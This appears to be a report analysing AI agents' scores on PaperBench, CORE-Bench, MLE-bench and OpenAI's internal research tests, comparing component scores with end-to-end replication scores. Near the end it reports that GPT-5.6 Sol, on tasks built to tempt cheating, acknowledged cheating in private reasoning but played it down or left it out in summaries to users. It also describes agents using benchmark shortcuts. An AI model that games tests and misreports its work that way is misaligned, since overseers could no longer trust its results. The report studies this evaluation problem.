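| Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | Code-Dev | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen |
| Aug 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% | Code-Dev | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen |
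| Oct 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.8% | Full, 3 | Codex | Not stated | Ofengenden and Andriushchenko |
| Oct 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 35.1% | Full, 3 | Claude Code | Not stated | Ofengenden and Andriushchenko |
| Oct 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 40.1% | Full, 3 | Codex | Not stated | Ofengenden and Andriushchenko |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the only 2026 model in the table with both a Code-Dev score and a full score. Its full score is 59 points below its Code-Dev score, compared with 19 points for o1, and is 35% of its Code-Dev score, compared with 56% for o1. At face value, the gap has widened on both measures.

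However, Sol's low full score is poor evidence that it writes good code and then fails to run it, because its two scores come from very different tests. Qwen's test gave it up to 12 hours per paper, while Ofengenden and Andriushchenko sometimes asked it to work for only a few minutes. Code criteria carry enough weight that meeting 90% of them in the short runs would alone have given Sol a full score of around 50%. It scored 31.8%, so unless code counts for much less in these three papers, Sol must have met far fewer code criteria than it did in Qwen's test. That could be due to the shorter time, harder papers or a stricter judge.

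Three papers are also too few to represent the benchmark. With IterativeAgent, o1's average score on a single paper ranged from 9.8% to 46.6%, so its average on three papers could have been anything from 13% to 43%, depending on which three were chosen. Astra scored 40.1% in a few hours or less, compared with o1's 24.4% in 12 hours. Full scores have probably risen, but by an unknown amount.

### What the 2025 relationship would predict

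Starace and colleagues fitted a straight line to o1's results on the two versions of the benchmark:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

At o1's average Code-Dev score of 43.4%, the line gives a full score of 24.5%, almost exactly what o1 achieved. At 93%, it gives 47%, which would put Qwen3.8-Max above the human baseline but less than halfway to a complete replication.

This figure is unreliable. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.48, so the Code-Dev score explained about 23% of the variation in the full score (0.48²). Starace and colleagues call the relationship weak and recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy preliminary indication. The line also describes only o1, and 93% is more than twice o1's average. o1's scores on easy and hard papers may not differ in the same way as the scores of o1 and a much better model.

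A more basic problem is that o1 hardly ever got its experiments to run, so its full score came almost entirely from code. The slope of the line, 0.45, is close to the code leaves' share of the weight. Extending the line to 93% therefore assumes that a 2026 model writes nearly perfect code and still gets almost none of it to work. On that line, even a Code-Dev score of 100% would give a full score of only 50%. But as Starace and colleagues point out, running correct code should produce the paper's results.

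The line also can't be used to test whether the gap has narrowed, because the gap always widens along it. As the Code-Dev score rises, the difference between the two scores grows and the ratio of full score to Code-Dev score falls. The human results hint that better performers do not stay on the line. Humans scored 72.4% on code, for which the line predicts a full score of 38%, but they reached 41.4%. This result covers only three papers, so the difference could be chance.

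The weights allow a rougher but safer estimate of the full score. It assumes that code leaves carry 55% of the weight and that Qwen3.8-Max would meet 93% of them in a full run, as it did on Code-Dev. Its full score would then fall between about 51%, if none of its experiments ran, and about 96%, if they all ran and matched the published results. A Code-Dev score of 93% therefore isn't enough to determine whether the agent can replicate a paper.

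A breakdown by criterion type, like the one in the 2025 appendix, would narrow this range considerably, but no one appears to have published one for a 2026 model. If such a model met 90% of the code criteria but only 5% of the result criteria, the ratio between the two would be barely higher than o1's with 36 hours. If it met 50% of the result criteria instead, the gap would have narrowed by every measure except the difference in points, which would be about the same as o1's.

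## How did agents come to reproduce results from existing code, and how much was the model's doing?

CORE-Bench gives agents a paper's code and tests whether they can reproduce its results, whereas PaperBench has them write the code from scratch. The gap between component and end-to-end scores has nearly closed on CORE-Bench, where the best end-to-end score rose from 21% in September 2024 to 95% in December 2025, and scores on corrected tasks were similar in 2026. Better models were necessary for this rise but don't explain it on their own, since Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) scored 42% with one scaffold and 78% with another.

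### Three levels of difficulty

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) has 270 tasks built from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The papers' code is in Python or R and comes from CodeOcean, a site where researchers publish code with everything needed to run it. Half the papers are for developing agents and half for testing them. Each task consists of one or more questions about the code's output, such as a neural network's test accuracy after epoch 10. An agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and accept any number within a 95% prediction interval, the range where another run's result should fall.

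Every paper appears at three levels, with the same questions each time:

- Easy: the agent receives the output of a successful run and has to find the answers in it.
- Medium: the agent receives a Dockerfile, which is a recipe for building a working software environment, and instructions for using it. It has to run the code and then read the output.
- Hard: the agent receives the code, the data and a README file. It has to install the software, work out which command to run, run it and read the output.

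The Easy score is therefore a component score for reading results, and the Hard score is an end-to-end score. The difference between them measures the effect of the execution stage. Siegel and colleagues tested AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, and CORE-Agent, their adaptation of it.

| 2024 agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Easy minus Hard | Hard ÷ Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, CORE-Agent | 60.0% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 38.5 points | 0.36 |
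| GPT-4o-mini, CORE-Agent | 44.4% | 32.6% | 16.3% | 28.1 points | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, AutoGPT | 35.6% | 37.8% | 6.7% | 28.9 points | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AutoGPT | 8.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 6.7 points | 0.25 |

The best agent, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o (May 2024), lost only two points between Easy and Medium, where it had to run the code in a prepared environment. It lost another 36 between Medium and Hard, where it had to install the software and find the right command itself. On failed Hard tasks, agents often tried to install the same library repeatedly until they reached the spending limit of $4 per task. When Siegel and colleagues raised the limit to $10, GPT-4o's score on the development papers rose only from 26% to 31%.

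Reading the output was also a weakness. Even at the Easy level, GPT-4o completed only 60% of tasks, and it answered 88% of text questions correctly but only 59% of questions about figures. If reading and execution were independent, dividing its Hard score of 21.5% by that 60% would mean it got the code to run properly on about 36% of tasks. This is a rough estimate, partly because CORE-Agent's prompts contain extra hints at the harder levels.

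### From 21% to 95%

Some of the same researchers later set up the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to compare models on shared tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers only the Hard level of CORE-Bench, so it can't directly show how the gap between scores at different levels changed.

In November 2025, HAL reported that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the CORE-Agent scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, where it scored 78%, and he also found mistakes in the grading. After checking Carlini's results, Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved*, raised the score to 95% and declared the benchmark solved on 3 December.

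The corrections affected nine tasks. For some, the three original runs had given identical results, so the prediction interval had no width and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other tasks had ambiguous questions, and the grader had rejected answers based on valid readings of them. Kapoor's team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks and dropped the ninth because its dataset was no longer online. Opus 4.5 still failed two tasks, one because of a software dependency and one because it picked the wrong results.

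HAL has no Easy scores, but its Hard scores limit how large the gap can be. An Easy score cannot exceed 100%, so an agent that scores 78% on Hard has a gap of at most 22 points, compared with 38.5 for GPT-4o in 2024. Its ratio of Hard to Easy is at least 0.78, compared with GPT-4o's 0.36. The gap therefore narrowed by both measures even without the corrections, and with them it is at most five points. The odds ratio has no such limit, since it would be infinite if the Easy score were 100%.

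### How much came from the model

The rise can be divided most simply by following the order in which the results appeared. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent raised the score by 21 points. Changing the scaffold to Claude Code then added 36, and correcting the grading added 18, for a total of about 74 after rounding. By this division, the model contributed less than a third of the rise.

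Even the 21 points aren't purely due to the model, because the two versions of CORE-Agent differ. Siegel and colleagues built theirs on AutoGPT, while HAL built its version on a different software library, smolagents. HAL also seems to have allowed more spending, because its run of Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) cost about $9 per task before any discount for reused text, more than twice the 2024 limit.

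HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard allows a better comparison because several Claude models ran in the same scaffolds on the same 45 tasks. The Generalist column shows results for HAL's own general-purpose scaffold. For that scaffold and CORE-Agent, the table gives the higher of each model's scores with and without a high reasoning setting.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Generalist | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
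| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 35.6% | 37.8% | not run |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 33.3% | not run | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 51.1% | 35.6% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 44.4% | 33.3% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 42.2% | 33.3% | 77.8% |

Between February and November, Claude's score rose by seven points in CORE-Agent and fell by four in the Generalist scaffold. In Claude Code, it rose by 31 points between May and November. OpenAI's models seemed not to improve in CORE-Agent, where GPT-4.1 (April 2025) scored 33% and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 27%. CORE-Agent scores alone would have suggested that models barely improved at reproducing results in 2025.

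The two Opus models' scores can't be used to divide credit cleanly between the model and the scaffold. Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the CORE-Agent scaffold. Switching only the scaffold, to Claude Code, lowered the score to 42%, as did switching only the model, to Opus 4.5. Making both changes raised it to 78%. The 36-point rise from 42% to 78% is therefore credited to whichever changes second, the model or the scaffold. Each score comes from a single run with a standard error of about seven points, so the nine-point drops may be chance, but the 36-point rise is too large to be explained that way.

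Kapoor was unsure why Opus 4.5 did so much better in Claude Code. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models for its own scaffold, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones. More data would help, but many combinations of model and scaffold have never been run because agent tests are expensive, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes in its analysis of HAL's results.

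### Faulty tasks and shortcuts

Kapoor's team corrected only the problems they found while checking Opus 4.5's answers. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) searched agents' logs more widely and found problems with 31 of the 45 Hard tasks. Fifteen tasks had errors, such as a wrong reference answer or missing data, and 20 had shortcuts that let an agent answer without reproducing the result. Four had both.

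In most of the shortcuts, the answer was already in a file in the repository. One task required the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default colour order.

Grading errors and shortcuts distort the gap in opposite directions. The grader marked answers wrong over tiny rounding differences, which mainly arise when an agent reruns the code. This probably lowered Hard scores more than Easy scores and made the gap look wider. Shortcuts make the gap look narrower, because looking up the answer instead of running the code makes a Hard task close to an Easy one. Both problems affect strong agents more. In 2024, most agents got stuck on installation, before a shortcut or a grading error could matter.

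Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added ten to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 90% on v1.1, compared with 95% on the old tasks after hand correction, and a difference of that size could easily be chance. If shortcuts had been responsible for most of the high scores, the scores should have collapsed on v1.1, so Opus 4.5's success was mostly genuine.

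### The scaffold question on corrected tasks

Nadgir and colleagues also ran three models in several scaffolds on v1.1. The developer's scaffold is Claude Code for the Opus models and OpenAI's Codex CLI for GPT-5.4, while OpenCode is an independent open-source scaffold. Reasoning settings vary between cells.

| Model | Developer's scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
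| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |

These results weaken the evidence for the scaffold effect seen in December 2025. Opus 4.5's advantage in Claude Code over CORE-Agent shrank from 36 points to eight points (three tasks). The same model's score in CORE-Agent rose from 42% to 82%. The corrected tasks and the settings may each explain part of this. On v1.1, CORE-Agent had five hours per task, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes and could retry up to three times. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.6 computed the right answer but ran out of time before submitting it.

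CORE-Agent produced both the best and the worst score in the table. GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks in CORE-Agent but solved each of them in at least one other scaffold. It evidently had the skills to solve them, although running it in several scaffolds also gave it more chances to succeed by chance.

Judging by the logs, a scaffold may hold a model back by making it less likely to choose methods that work. When code crashed, agents that found the cause and made a targeted fix succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that abandoned the original code and rewrote it. Agents chose the targeted fix 82% of the time in Codex CLI and 49% in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 also took its answer from an image of a figure in 56% of CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI, where it usually got the number from the code's text output. Reading a figure worked well after a clean run, but only about half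 the time when agents resorted to it after the code had failed.

A new release of the same scaffold can change an agent's results in ways that could be mistaken for a change in the model. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130.0. In the newer version, the model issued fewer commands and wrote a quarter as much text.

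With Codex CLI held at version 0.122, GPT-5 scored 85% on v1.1, and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.4 both scored 95%. GPT-5's score is the most surprising, because the same model had scored 27% on HAL with CORE-Agent. The tasks differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but GPT-5, a model from August 2025, could probably do most of this work months before anyone declared the benchmark solved. The gap seems to have closed earlier than the leaderboard showed, because the leaderboard relied on a scaffold that didn't suit the newer models.

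### Other fields and repeated runs

If developers adjusted their agents to CORE-Bench over time, high scores would not carry over to other work. To check, Nadgir and colleagues built CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), which has 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. They ran 12 configurations of OpenAI models in Codex CLI, which averaged 91% on the new tasks and 94% on CORE-Bench v1.1, so most of the skill transferred to new fields.

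This is a fairly weak test. Nadgir and colleagues dropped five of the original OOD tasks after examining tasks that Codex CLI agents had got wrong. The dropped tasks may well have been faulty, but looking for faults only among failed tasks can only raise scores. They also conclude that the top agents on OOD are statistically indistinguishable, which is one of the conditions for saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). With so few tasks, however, two scores had to differ by 29 points to count as different.

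Nadgir and colleagues ran five OpenAI models in Codex CLI five more times each and asked them afterwards how confident they were. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence predicted which answers were right no better than chance. They were less confident when more of their commands had failed, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether the final answer was right.

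A researcher who uses such an agent therefore can't tell which results need checking. This matters most when a project depends on many reproductions, because at least one is likely to be wrong.

### Working with people on ordinary papers

CORE-Bench contains only code that Siegel and colleagues had managed to run. The code must finish within 45 minutes and start with a fairly simple command. To see how agents do on less carefully selected papers, Nadgir and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 20 papers, ten from machine learning and ten from social science. Five people made 50 attempts to reproduce a chosen result, half with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and half with no AI tools. Each attempt was limited to three hours.

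Attempts without the agent took 2.11 times as long as attempts with it (roughly 1.6 to 2.8, based on the standard error). The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 manual attempts reached the time limit and none of the attempts with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, it did everything itself after a person started it.

The trial supports the claim that agents can now handle the execution stage. On papers the agents completed alone, they left two of 114 obstacles unresolved, while people working on the same papers left 11 of 60. However, the five participants had co-written the study and knew when they were using an agent, which may have affected how they worked. The machine learning papers had all won awards and may have had better code than most.

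The trial's results on correctness are less encouraging. People working with the agent matched the published result in 18 of 25 attempts (72%), compared with 15 of 25 (60%) for people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Even 72% is well below the scores above 90% on CORE-Bench. Some of the failures were probably due to problems with the papers, since Nadgir and colleagues had not checked beforehand that every result was reproducible and counted an attempt as a failure if the published code lacked the necessary steps. But researchers outside a benchmark face the same uncertainty and have to work out whether the agent or the paper is wrong.

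The trial also excluded papers expected to need more than 45 minutes of computing, but one paper that was included would have required training 40 models from scratch. The agent estimated that this would take more than ten days and asked what to do. The agent and the researcher used the authors' trained models instead, so they tested the published evaluation but not the training behind it.

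## Have medals in machine learning competitions risen faster than valid submissions?

Medals have risen much faster than valid submissions in percentage points, but valid submissions had much less room to rise. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) contains 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The best agent of October 2024 made a valid submission in 83% of attempts and won a medal in 17%. In November 2026, an agent with the same 24-hour limit made a valid submission in every competition and won a medal in 71% of them. The gap between the two rates therefore narrowed, both as a difference and as a ratio. However, the odds of a valid submission rose faster than the odds of a medal until valid submissions reached 100%.

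### What valid submissions and medals measure

The agent receives the competition's description and data, trains a model, and submits a file of the model's predictions for a hidden test set. It can use a tool that checks whether the file is valid but doesn't reveal its score. *MLEvolve* (2026) defines a valid submission as one that passes checks of format and correctness. The valid-submission rate is therefore a component score for how often an agent runs a pipeline to the end. It is undemanding, because a crude model's predictions pass as easily as a good model's.

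The medal rate is the end-to-end score. An agent wins a medal if its submission would have ranked high enough on the competition's final human leaderboard. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 in those with 250 to 999, and the top 10% in those with 1,000 or more. Chan and colleagues count only nine people who have won medals in 75 or more Kaggle competitions, so a perfect score would be extraordinary for a person. Agents have an advantage over the original competitors because they can use methods and software that didn't exist at the time.

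MLE-bench covers less of the research process than EXP-Bench or PaperBench. Its Kaggle competitions provide a clear problem, clean data and a single metric to improve, whereas researchers often have to define the problem and choose the dataset and metric themselves.

### The 2024 agents

Chan and colleagues gave each agent up to 24 hours and one A10 GPU per competition. They ran every combination of model and scaffold at least three times and averaged the results.

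| Model | Scaffold | Valid | Medal | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE | 82.8% | 16.9% | 66 points | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | AIDE | 54.9% | 8.7% | 46 points | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | AIDE | 51.1% | 7.6% | 44 points | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | AIDE | 27.3% | 3.0% | 24 points | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 52.0% | 4.4% | 48 points | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | MLAB | 44.3% | 0.8% | 44 points | 0.02 |

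With AIDE, the better models had a wider gap in points but a narrower one as a ratio, as the product model predicts. Many failures were basic. Agents often didn't use the checking tool, although their instructions encouraged them to. Some ended their runs early by running commands that filled the machine's memory or disk.

The scaffold affected medals far more than valid submissions. When GPT-4o ran in AIDE instead of MLAB, its valid-submission rate was 11 percentage points higher, while its medal rate was about 11 times as high. AIDE was designed for Kaggle competitions and keeps prompting the model to improve its solution until time runs out or the model has produced 500 versions. MLAB and OpenHands are general-purpose scaffolds, and their agents sometimes stopped within minutes.

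Extra attempts also made a large difference. o1-preview's score doubled to 34.1% when a medal in any of eight attempts counted. GPT-4o needed six attempts to reach 17.0%, about the same as o1-preview with one. Extra time helped less. GPT-4o's medal rate rose only from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours. Hardware made little difference, with GPT-4o winning medals in 9.1% of attempts without a GPU and 10.2% with two. Chan and colleagues found no sign in the logs they read that it had tried to use the second GPU.

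### From 17% to 71%

*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists published results on all 75 competitions alongside those of its own agent. The table below shows some agents with known valid-submission rates, including the agent from *MARS* (2026). The results are undated, so the table gives the models' release dates.

| Agent | Model | GPU and time limit | Valid | Medal | Difference | Ratio |
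|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview (September 2024) | A10, 24 hours | 82.8% | 16.9% | 66 points | 0.20 |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | A100, 12 hours | 93.3% | 29.3% | 64 points | 0.31 |
| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | A800, 24 hours | 96.9% | 43.6% | 53 points | 0.45 |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 (August 2025) | V100, 12 hours | 53.3% | 35.1% | 18 points | 0.66 |
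| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | A100, 24 hours | 98.7% | 56.0% | 43 points | 0.57 |
| AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A100, 24 hours | 100% | 63.1% | 37 points | 0.63 |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | H200, 12 hours | 100% | 65.3% | 35 points | 0.65 |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | A100, 24 hours | 100% | 70.7% | 29 points | 0.71 |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | A100, 48 hours | 100% | 76.0% | 24 points | 0.76 |

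Pro² Agent also uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as a supervisor. Several agents without a published valid-submission rate had similar medal rates. Famou-Agent 2.0 with Gemini 3 Pro reached 64.4%, and AIBuildAI-2 with Claude Opus 4.7 matched Pro² Agent's 70.7%. Chen and colleagues ran Pro² Agent only once at each time limit, so the four extra medals it won in 48 hours could be due to chance.

None of these agents kept the same scaffold through successive models, so the table doesn't show how much of the rise came from better models. The scaffold clearly still matters, since three agents using Gemini 3 Pro with a 24-hour limit won medals in 50.7%, 56.0% and 64.4% of competitions. Chen and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on the 22 easiest competitions, using the same Gemini models throughout. The agent's first complete solution won a medal 12.1% of the time with a simple loop that wrote and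 revised code, and 57.6% of the time with Pro² Agent's scaffold, which investigates the problem and looks for suitable methods before writing the solution.

The time limit may matter more than it did for GPT-4o. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes an agent that won a medal in at least one of three runs in 54 competitions, but it won only 35 of those medals within four hours. Agents with 12 hours are therefore at a disadvantage against agents with 24, although faster hardware can partly make up for the shorter time.

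Repeated attempts seem to matter less. ScienceFlow won a medal in at least one of its three runs in 54 competitions, or 72% of the benchmark. Its average for a single run was 70.2%, so it must have won medals in nearly the same competitions each time. Eight attempts doubled o1-preview's score, whereas three added less than two points to ScienceFlow's. Most of ScienceFlow's remaining failures were therefore probably due to competitions that were consistently too hard for it, not bad luck.

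### What the ceiling hides

Between o1-preview and Pro² Agent's 24-hour run, the medal rate rose by 54 percentage points, while the valid-submission rate rose by 17 to reach 100%. When every submission is valid, the difference between the two rates is the share of competitions without a medal, and the ratio of medals to valid submissions is the medal rate. Both measures of the gap then improve whenever the medal rate does, so they add no information to it.

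Measured in odds, however, valid submissions rose faster than medals. From o1-preview to MARS, the odds of a valid submission grew about 16-fold, from 4.8 to 76, while the odds of a medal grew about sixfold, from 0.20 to 1.27. The odds ratio between the two rose from 24 to 60, so the gap widened by this measure. But this result depends on very few failures. If MARS's 98.7% valid-submission rate comes from three runs of each competition, about three of its 225 runs had no valid submission. Three more such failures would have halved its odds ratio.

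Pro² Agent's odds ratio has no finite value because none of its 75 submissions failed. But an agent with a true failure rate of 4% would still have about a 5% chance of completing 75 competitions without a failure. At that rate, Pro² Agent's odds ratio would be about 10, much lower than o1-preview's. The data are therefore not enough to show whether the gap has widened or narrowed by this measure.

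Finishing more often accounts for roughly 4 to 12 points of the 54-point rise in the medal rate, depending on the share of valid submissions assumed to win medals. Better submissions account for the rest. About 20% of o1-preview's valid submissions won a medal. If all its submissions had been valid and the same share had won, its medal rate would have been only 3.5 points higher. At Pro² Agent's rate of 71%, the additional valid submissions would have added 12 points. Some of the improvement in submissions may still come from better execution that the valid-submission rate doesn't capture, because an agent that can run long training jobs reliably can test more ideas and train larger models.

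A low valid-submission rate can make the gap between valid submissions and medals look narrow. R&D-Agent made valid submissions in only 53.3% of competitions, yet its gap of 18 points is the smallest in the table. Results by difficulty in *MARS* help explain this. R&D-Agent's valid-submission rate was 77.3% and its medal rate 68.2% on the 22 easiest competitions, compared with 47.4% and 21.1% on the 38 of medium difficulty. It made valid submissions more often where medals were easier to win, which raised the share of those submissions that won medals. Its valid-submission rate was identical in all three runs, so it probably failed on the same competitions each time.

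*The FM Agent* (2025), which describes Famou-Agent, emphasises the system's nearly perfect valid-submission rate as evidence of reliability. On the easiest competitions, Famou-Agent always made a valid submission but won medals in 62.1% of them, a lower rate than R&D-Agent's.

Medal rates also have drawbacks, because they don't measure progress above or below the medal threshold. In one image-recognition competition, 150 human teams had perfect scores of 1.0, so an agent that scored 0.99996 would win no medal, as *MLE-World* (2026) points out. The same work compared two agents, AIDE and Fusion, on 17 competitions. AIDE made valid submissions in 78.4% of runs and won gold medals in 11.8%, while Fusion made valid submissions in 96.1% and won gold medals in 5.9%. Despite winning fewer gold medals, Fusion ranked about ten percentile points higher on average. Each agent had three runs per competition,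 so the gold-medal rates correspond to only six medals for AIDE and three for Fusion.

### One developer's models on 30 competitions

OpenAI tests its models on a subset of MLE-bench competitions, so one developer's models can be compared over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the subset as 30 of the most interesting and diverse competitions among those under 50 GB and 10 hours. A model succeeds if it wins at least a bronze medal. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 (April 2026) did better than GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026).

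The scores may not have risen at every step. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2-Codex on the 30 competitions in December 2025, and it may have scored below the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although this is unconfirmed. That would contrast with PaperBench-10, where GPT-5.2-Codex beat the older model. But it would not be strong evidence that the newer model was worse at machine learning, because each competition is worth 3.3 points and a single run of a model that wins medals half the time could have a standard error of up to nine points.

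Medal rates on this set aren't comparable with those on all 75 competitions because OpenAI chose the competitions in the set partly for their size. The set is also a poor measure of the gap because OpenAI defines success only by medals, so a higher score could come from more valid submissions, better ones, or both.

### Could the agents have learned the answers?

Winning solutions to Kaggle competitions are often public, so models may have seen them during training. If so, the gap would look narrower than it is, because knowing the winning approach helps an agent much more with winning a medal than with producing a valid submission.

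Chan and colleagues tested in two ways whether familiarity with the competitions had raised GPT-4o's scores. They measured how familiar its underlying model was with each competition's web page and most popular discussion posts, using the probability the model assigned to each successive word, and found no correlation between familiarity and GPT-4o's performance. They also rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

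These results are reassuring about GPT-4o but not about later models, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. A model that has a better memory, or is better at applying remembered strategies, could benefit more from what it remembers. Even in 2024, they found that GPT-4's underlying model could recite several rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset after seeing the first few.

Newer agents may also find existing solutions while they work. Pro² Agent searches the web and academic papers for suitable methods. MLE-bench's rules forbid agents from looking at solutions online, but a search for the best method for a problem can easily lead to one unless the developer blocks access to it. The original benchmark includes a program that compares an agent's code with the top public solutions and disqualifies close copies. This program is much less likely to catch an agent that borrows the general strategy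 but writes its own code.

Agents may also learn from the test set. The official leaderboard lists submissions that used test-set feedback separately, and Chen and colleagues excluded them from their comparison. *Praxist* (2026) reports that its developers found problems in their own runs on nine of the 75 competitions, discarded the work behind the best attempt in each, and substituted a submission from a clean run. This lowered the medal in four of the nine.

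Agents don't always disclose their shortcuts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine learning tasks with impossibly high target scores to see whether it would cheat. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model often described its strategies as cheating in its private reasoning but played them down or left them out when it summarised its work for the user. An agent's own account of how it won a medal is therefore not enough to rule out cheating, though these tasks were designed to tempt the model and don't show how often agents cheat on MLE-bench.

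### MLE-Bench Revised

In July 2026, OpenAI replaced its 30-competition set with the 72-problem MLE-Bench Revised as part of a wider update of its research tests. It kept the original tasks that best distinguished between models and replaced saturated or uninformative ones with problems released in 2025 and 2026. The new problems include a 2025 challenge on predicting how cells behave from the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, and a 2026 challenge from OpenADMET, a drug-discovery project.

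OpenAI also changed the rules so that agents can now make up to three submissions to a leaderboard and see how each scores on the test set. In the original version, they could check only whether a submission was valid. The feedback makes the task more like a real Kaggle competition, where people can usually submit several times a day, but it also lets an agent choose a solution partly because it happened to do well on that test set.

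OpenAI now scores models against machine-generated solutions instead of human competitors. A system that spends extra computation on each problem first generates a range of solutions that do well on the hidden test set. OpenAI then ranks the tested model's solution, produced without that system, against this range. A solution that beats 60% of the reference solutions scores at the 60th percentile. On the old set, a score of 60% would have meant medals in 18 of 30 competitions.

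The two series therefore can't be joined, even after correcting for the change in problems. A model could beat most human teams in a competition and still rank low against strong AI solutions, or rank high against them without reaching the human medal threshold. The same solution's score could also fall if OpenAI later generates a new reference range with a better model. Linking the two series would require running the same models on both versions, and even that would give only a rough conversion. OpenAI says the revised version is closer to saturation than the original but better at distinguishing between models.

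The new problems reduce the risk of contamination but don't remove it. A model can't have memorised solutions published after its training cutoff. But the retained problems have been public for years, and models trained in late 2026 may have seen solutions to competitions that ended in 2025. Agents with web access can also find solutions published after the cutoff. A better test would compare each model's scores on problems from before and after its cutoff. If the two groups were equally difficult and the model scored much higher on the older problems, memorisation would be a likely explanation.

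## What do the developers' own research tests show?

OpenAI and Anthropic test their models partly on their own internal research work. The results suggest that agents have become much better at long tasks since late 2025. But neither company appears to have published a component score and an end-to-end score for the same tasks, so their tests can't show the size of the gap. OpenAI's tests came closest to such a comparison in the first half of 2026. Its models were then nearing the maximum score on a test of writing code changes, but the best of three models scored only 5.8% on problems that had each delayed a team by more than a day. OpenAI dropped both tests in July.

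### Writing code changes

In a test called OpenAI PRs, agents try to reproduce pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) made by OpenAI employees. The agent receives the code as it was before the change and a description of what the change should do, then edits the files using a command line and Python. Hidden tests then run on the edited code, and OpenAI counts the attempt as a success only if it passes all of them.

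Although the marking is all-or-nothing, the result is a component score, because someone at OpenAI has already decided what to change and the agent doesn't have to run a research experiment with the new code or interpret the results. In December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 tuned for coding, scored the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking.

By April 2026, OpenAI was using Monorepo-Bench, which applies the same procedure to changes in one large internal repository. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 (April 2026) did slightly better on this test than the comparison models. In July, OpenAI said Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated. Scores on the two tests can't be treated as a single series, because OpenAI hasn't shown that the tasks are equally hard.

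OpenAI introduced its pull-request test to measure progress towards automating the job of its research engineers. But when Monorepo-Bench neared saturation, OpenAI did not conclude that its models could do that job, which evidently involves more than making a specified change correctly. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "High" capability in AI self-improvement as equivalent to a strong mid-career research engineer. None of the three GPT-5.6 models reached that level in July 2026.

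### Debugging experiments

OpenAI's research debugging test covers a harder part of the job. It contains 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, and experienced researchers took hours or days to solve them. Many require searching through large amounts of information, but not building new infrastructure. The test also includes six tasks about experiments in which a model misbehaved or a training environment was faulty. The agent must find the problem without any hint about what to look for.

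GPT-5.5 (April 2026) had a median score of 50.5%, which OpenAI says was not a significant improvement on GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) did meaningfully better than both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 78.05% for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). The odds of success rose from 1.0 for GPT-5.5 to 3.6 for GPT-6 Astra, a factor of about three and a half.

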